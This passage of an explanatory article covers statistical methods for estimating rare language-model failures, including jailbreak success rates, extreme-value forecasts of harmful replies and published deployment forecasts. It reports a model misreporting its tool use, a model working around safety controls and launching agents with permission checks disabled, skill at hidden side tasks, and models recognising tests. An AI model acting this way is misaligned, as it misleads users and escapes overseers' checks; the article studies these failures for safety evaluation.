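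The second test concerned jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to break its safety rules. Wang and colleagues used 40,320 recorded steps of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B to estimate the chance of a jailbreak when between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 users are attackers. Their best version came within 2.6% of the reference values on average. However, they acknowledge that the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the estimates may be off from the true values by much more than 2.6%.

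In addition, failures were rare in this test mostly because the researchers assumed that attackers were rare. Attacks succeeded 5–25% of the time, and the researchers multiplied these rates by the assumed share of attackers. They also assumed that ordinary users would cause almost no failures. The test therefore did not show that the method can find a failure that is rare even among attacks.

Under SCARCE's assumptions, its estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the true value. This mathematical guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, and an underestimate is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

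*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to replies as the model writes them. It uses signals from inside the model to repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards unfinished replies that look more likely to end in the failure.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Testers can also use near misses to forecast failures they have not yet seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the chance that a given query produces a harmful reply. Most queries have a tiny chance, but the worst query in 100,000 is likely to be worse than the worst in 1,000. They convert each chance *p* into a score,

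score = −log(−log *p*)

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to larger numbers of queries.

On such a line, −log *p* shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in a million chance of a harmful reply and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is then 2.67, which is a chance of about 0.2%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is 1.78, or about 1.7%.

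Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence of instructions, because estimating the chance of any useful answer requires many samples per query.

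The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues call both methods biased, since an unbiased one "should underestimate 50% of the time". For estimators, "unbiased" instead means correct on average. The 1,000-trial estimate meets that standard, yet it is too low 90% of the time. For a safety test, a method that tends to overestimate is usually better.

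The line depends on only ten points, so an unlucky sample of queries can tilt it. The forecasts in these experiments covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test contained, whereas people send popular models billions of queries a day.

### What developers' numbers can establish

OpenAI has published forecasts of rare misbehaviour together with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the identifying details and the last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. Another model then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts after its release but before looking at the results, which came from about 700,000 conversations. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

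| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The observed rate is based on about 250 cases, enough to estimate it to within about 13%. The forecast was based on only about three cases in roughly 200,000 earlier conversations. Chance could explain a forecast that was off by a factor of two or three, but not by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service. Simulating more conversations would have made the forecast more precise, but would not have corrected the error caused by those differences.

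For 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were more accurate than the assumption that nothing would change. These included eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half.

The researchers also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in the 700,000 conversations and found none. If the search caught every case, the rule of three would rule out any kind more common than about 1 in 230,000. They assumed only that it would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, which raised the limit to about 1 in 35,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million. The chance of missing it is about 90%, the same as for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in 1,000 trials. With a billion conversations a day,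 such a failure would happen about 100 times a day.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a rate close to the one in the opening example. While monitoring its own use, the company found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls and, very rarely, starting other agents with permission checks switched off. This happened in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", or less than 1 in 10,000. The executive summary does not give the number of completions monitored, so a reader cannot calculate a margin of error from it.

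The number of completions matters even more for behaviours that the monitoring did not find, such as overtly malicious actions. Finding none in 30,000 completions would put the rate below 1 in 10,000, and finding none in 30 million would put it below 1 in 10 million. Both limits assume that the monitor catches every case. If it catches only half, the limits double, and if it never recognises a certain kind of deception, no number of completions can limit the estimated rate of that deception. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

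### Whether the tests resemble use

Every calculation so far assumes that the tests are a fair sample of future use. Importance sampling corrects for changes to the system, but not for kinds of questions missing from the tests. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and note that attackers may adapt to the model. When Wang and colleagues applied SCARCE to a new style of jailbreak, its error rose to about 42%. It fell to 2.9% only after they recalibrated the method with labelled examples of the new attacks.

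Recent conversations are a better sample than invented questions, but they come from people using an older model. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

A language model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 99–100% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Finding no failures in tests that the model can recognise so easily is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, although these results do not prove that it behaves better in tests.

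A small difference between tests and actual use can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose the tests left out a kind of use that makes up 1% of the total. After 30,000 trials without a failure, a tester can put the failure rate for the other 99% below 1 in 10,000. But the system might fail every time in the untested 1%, so its overall failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. Another 30,000 trials of the same kind would barely lower that upper limit.
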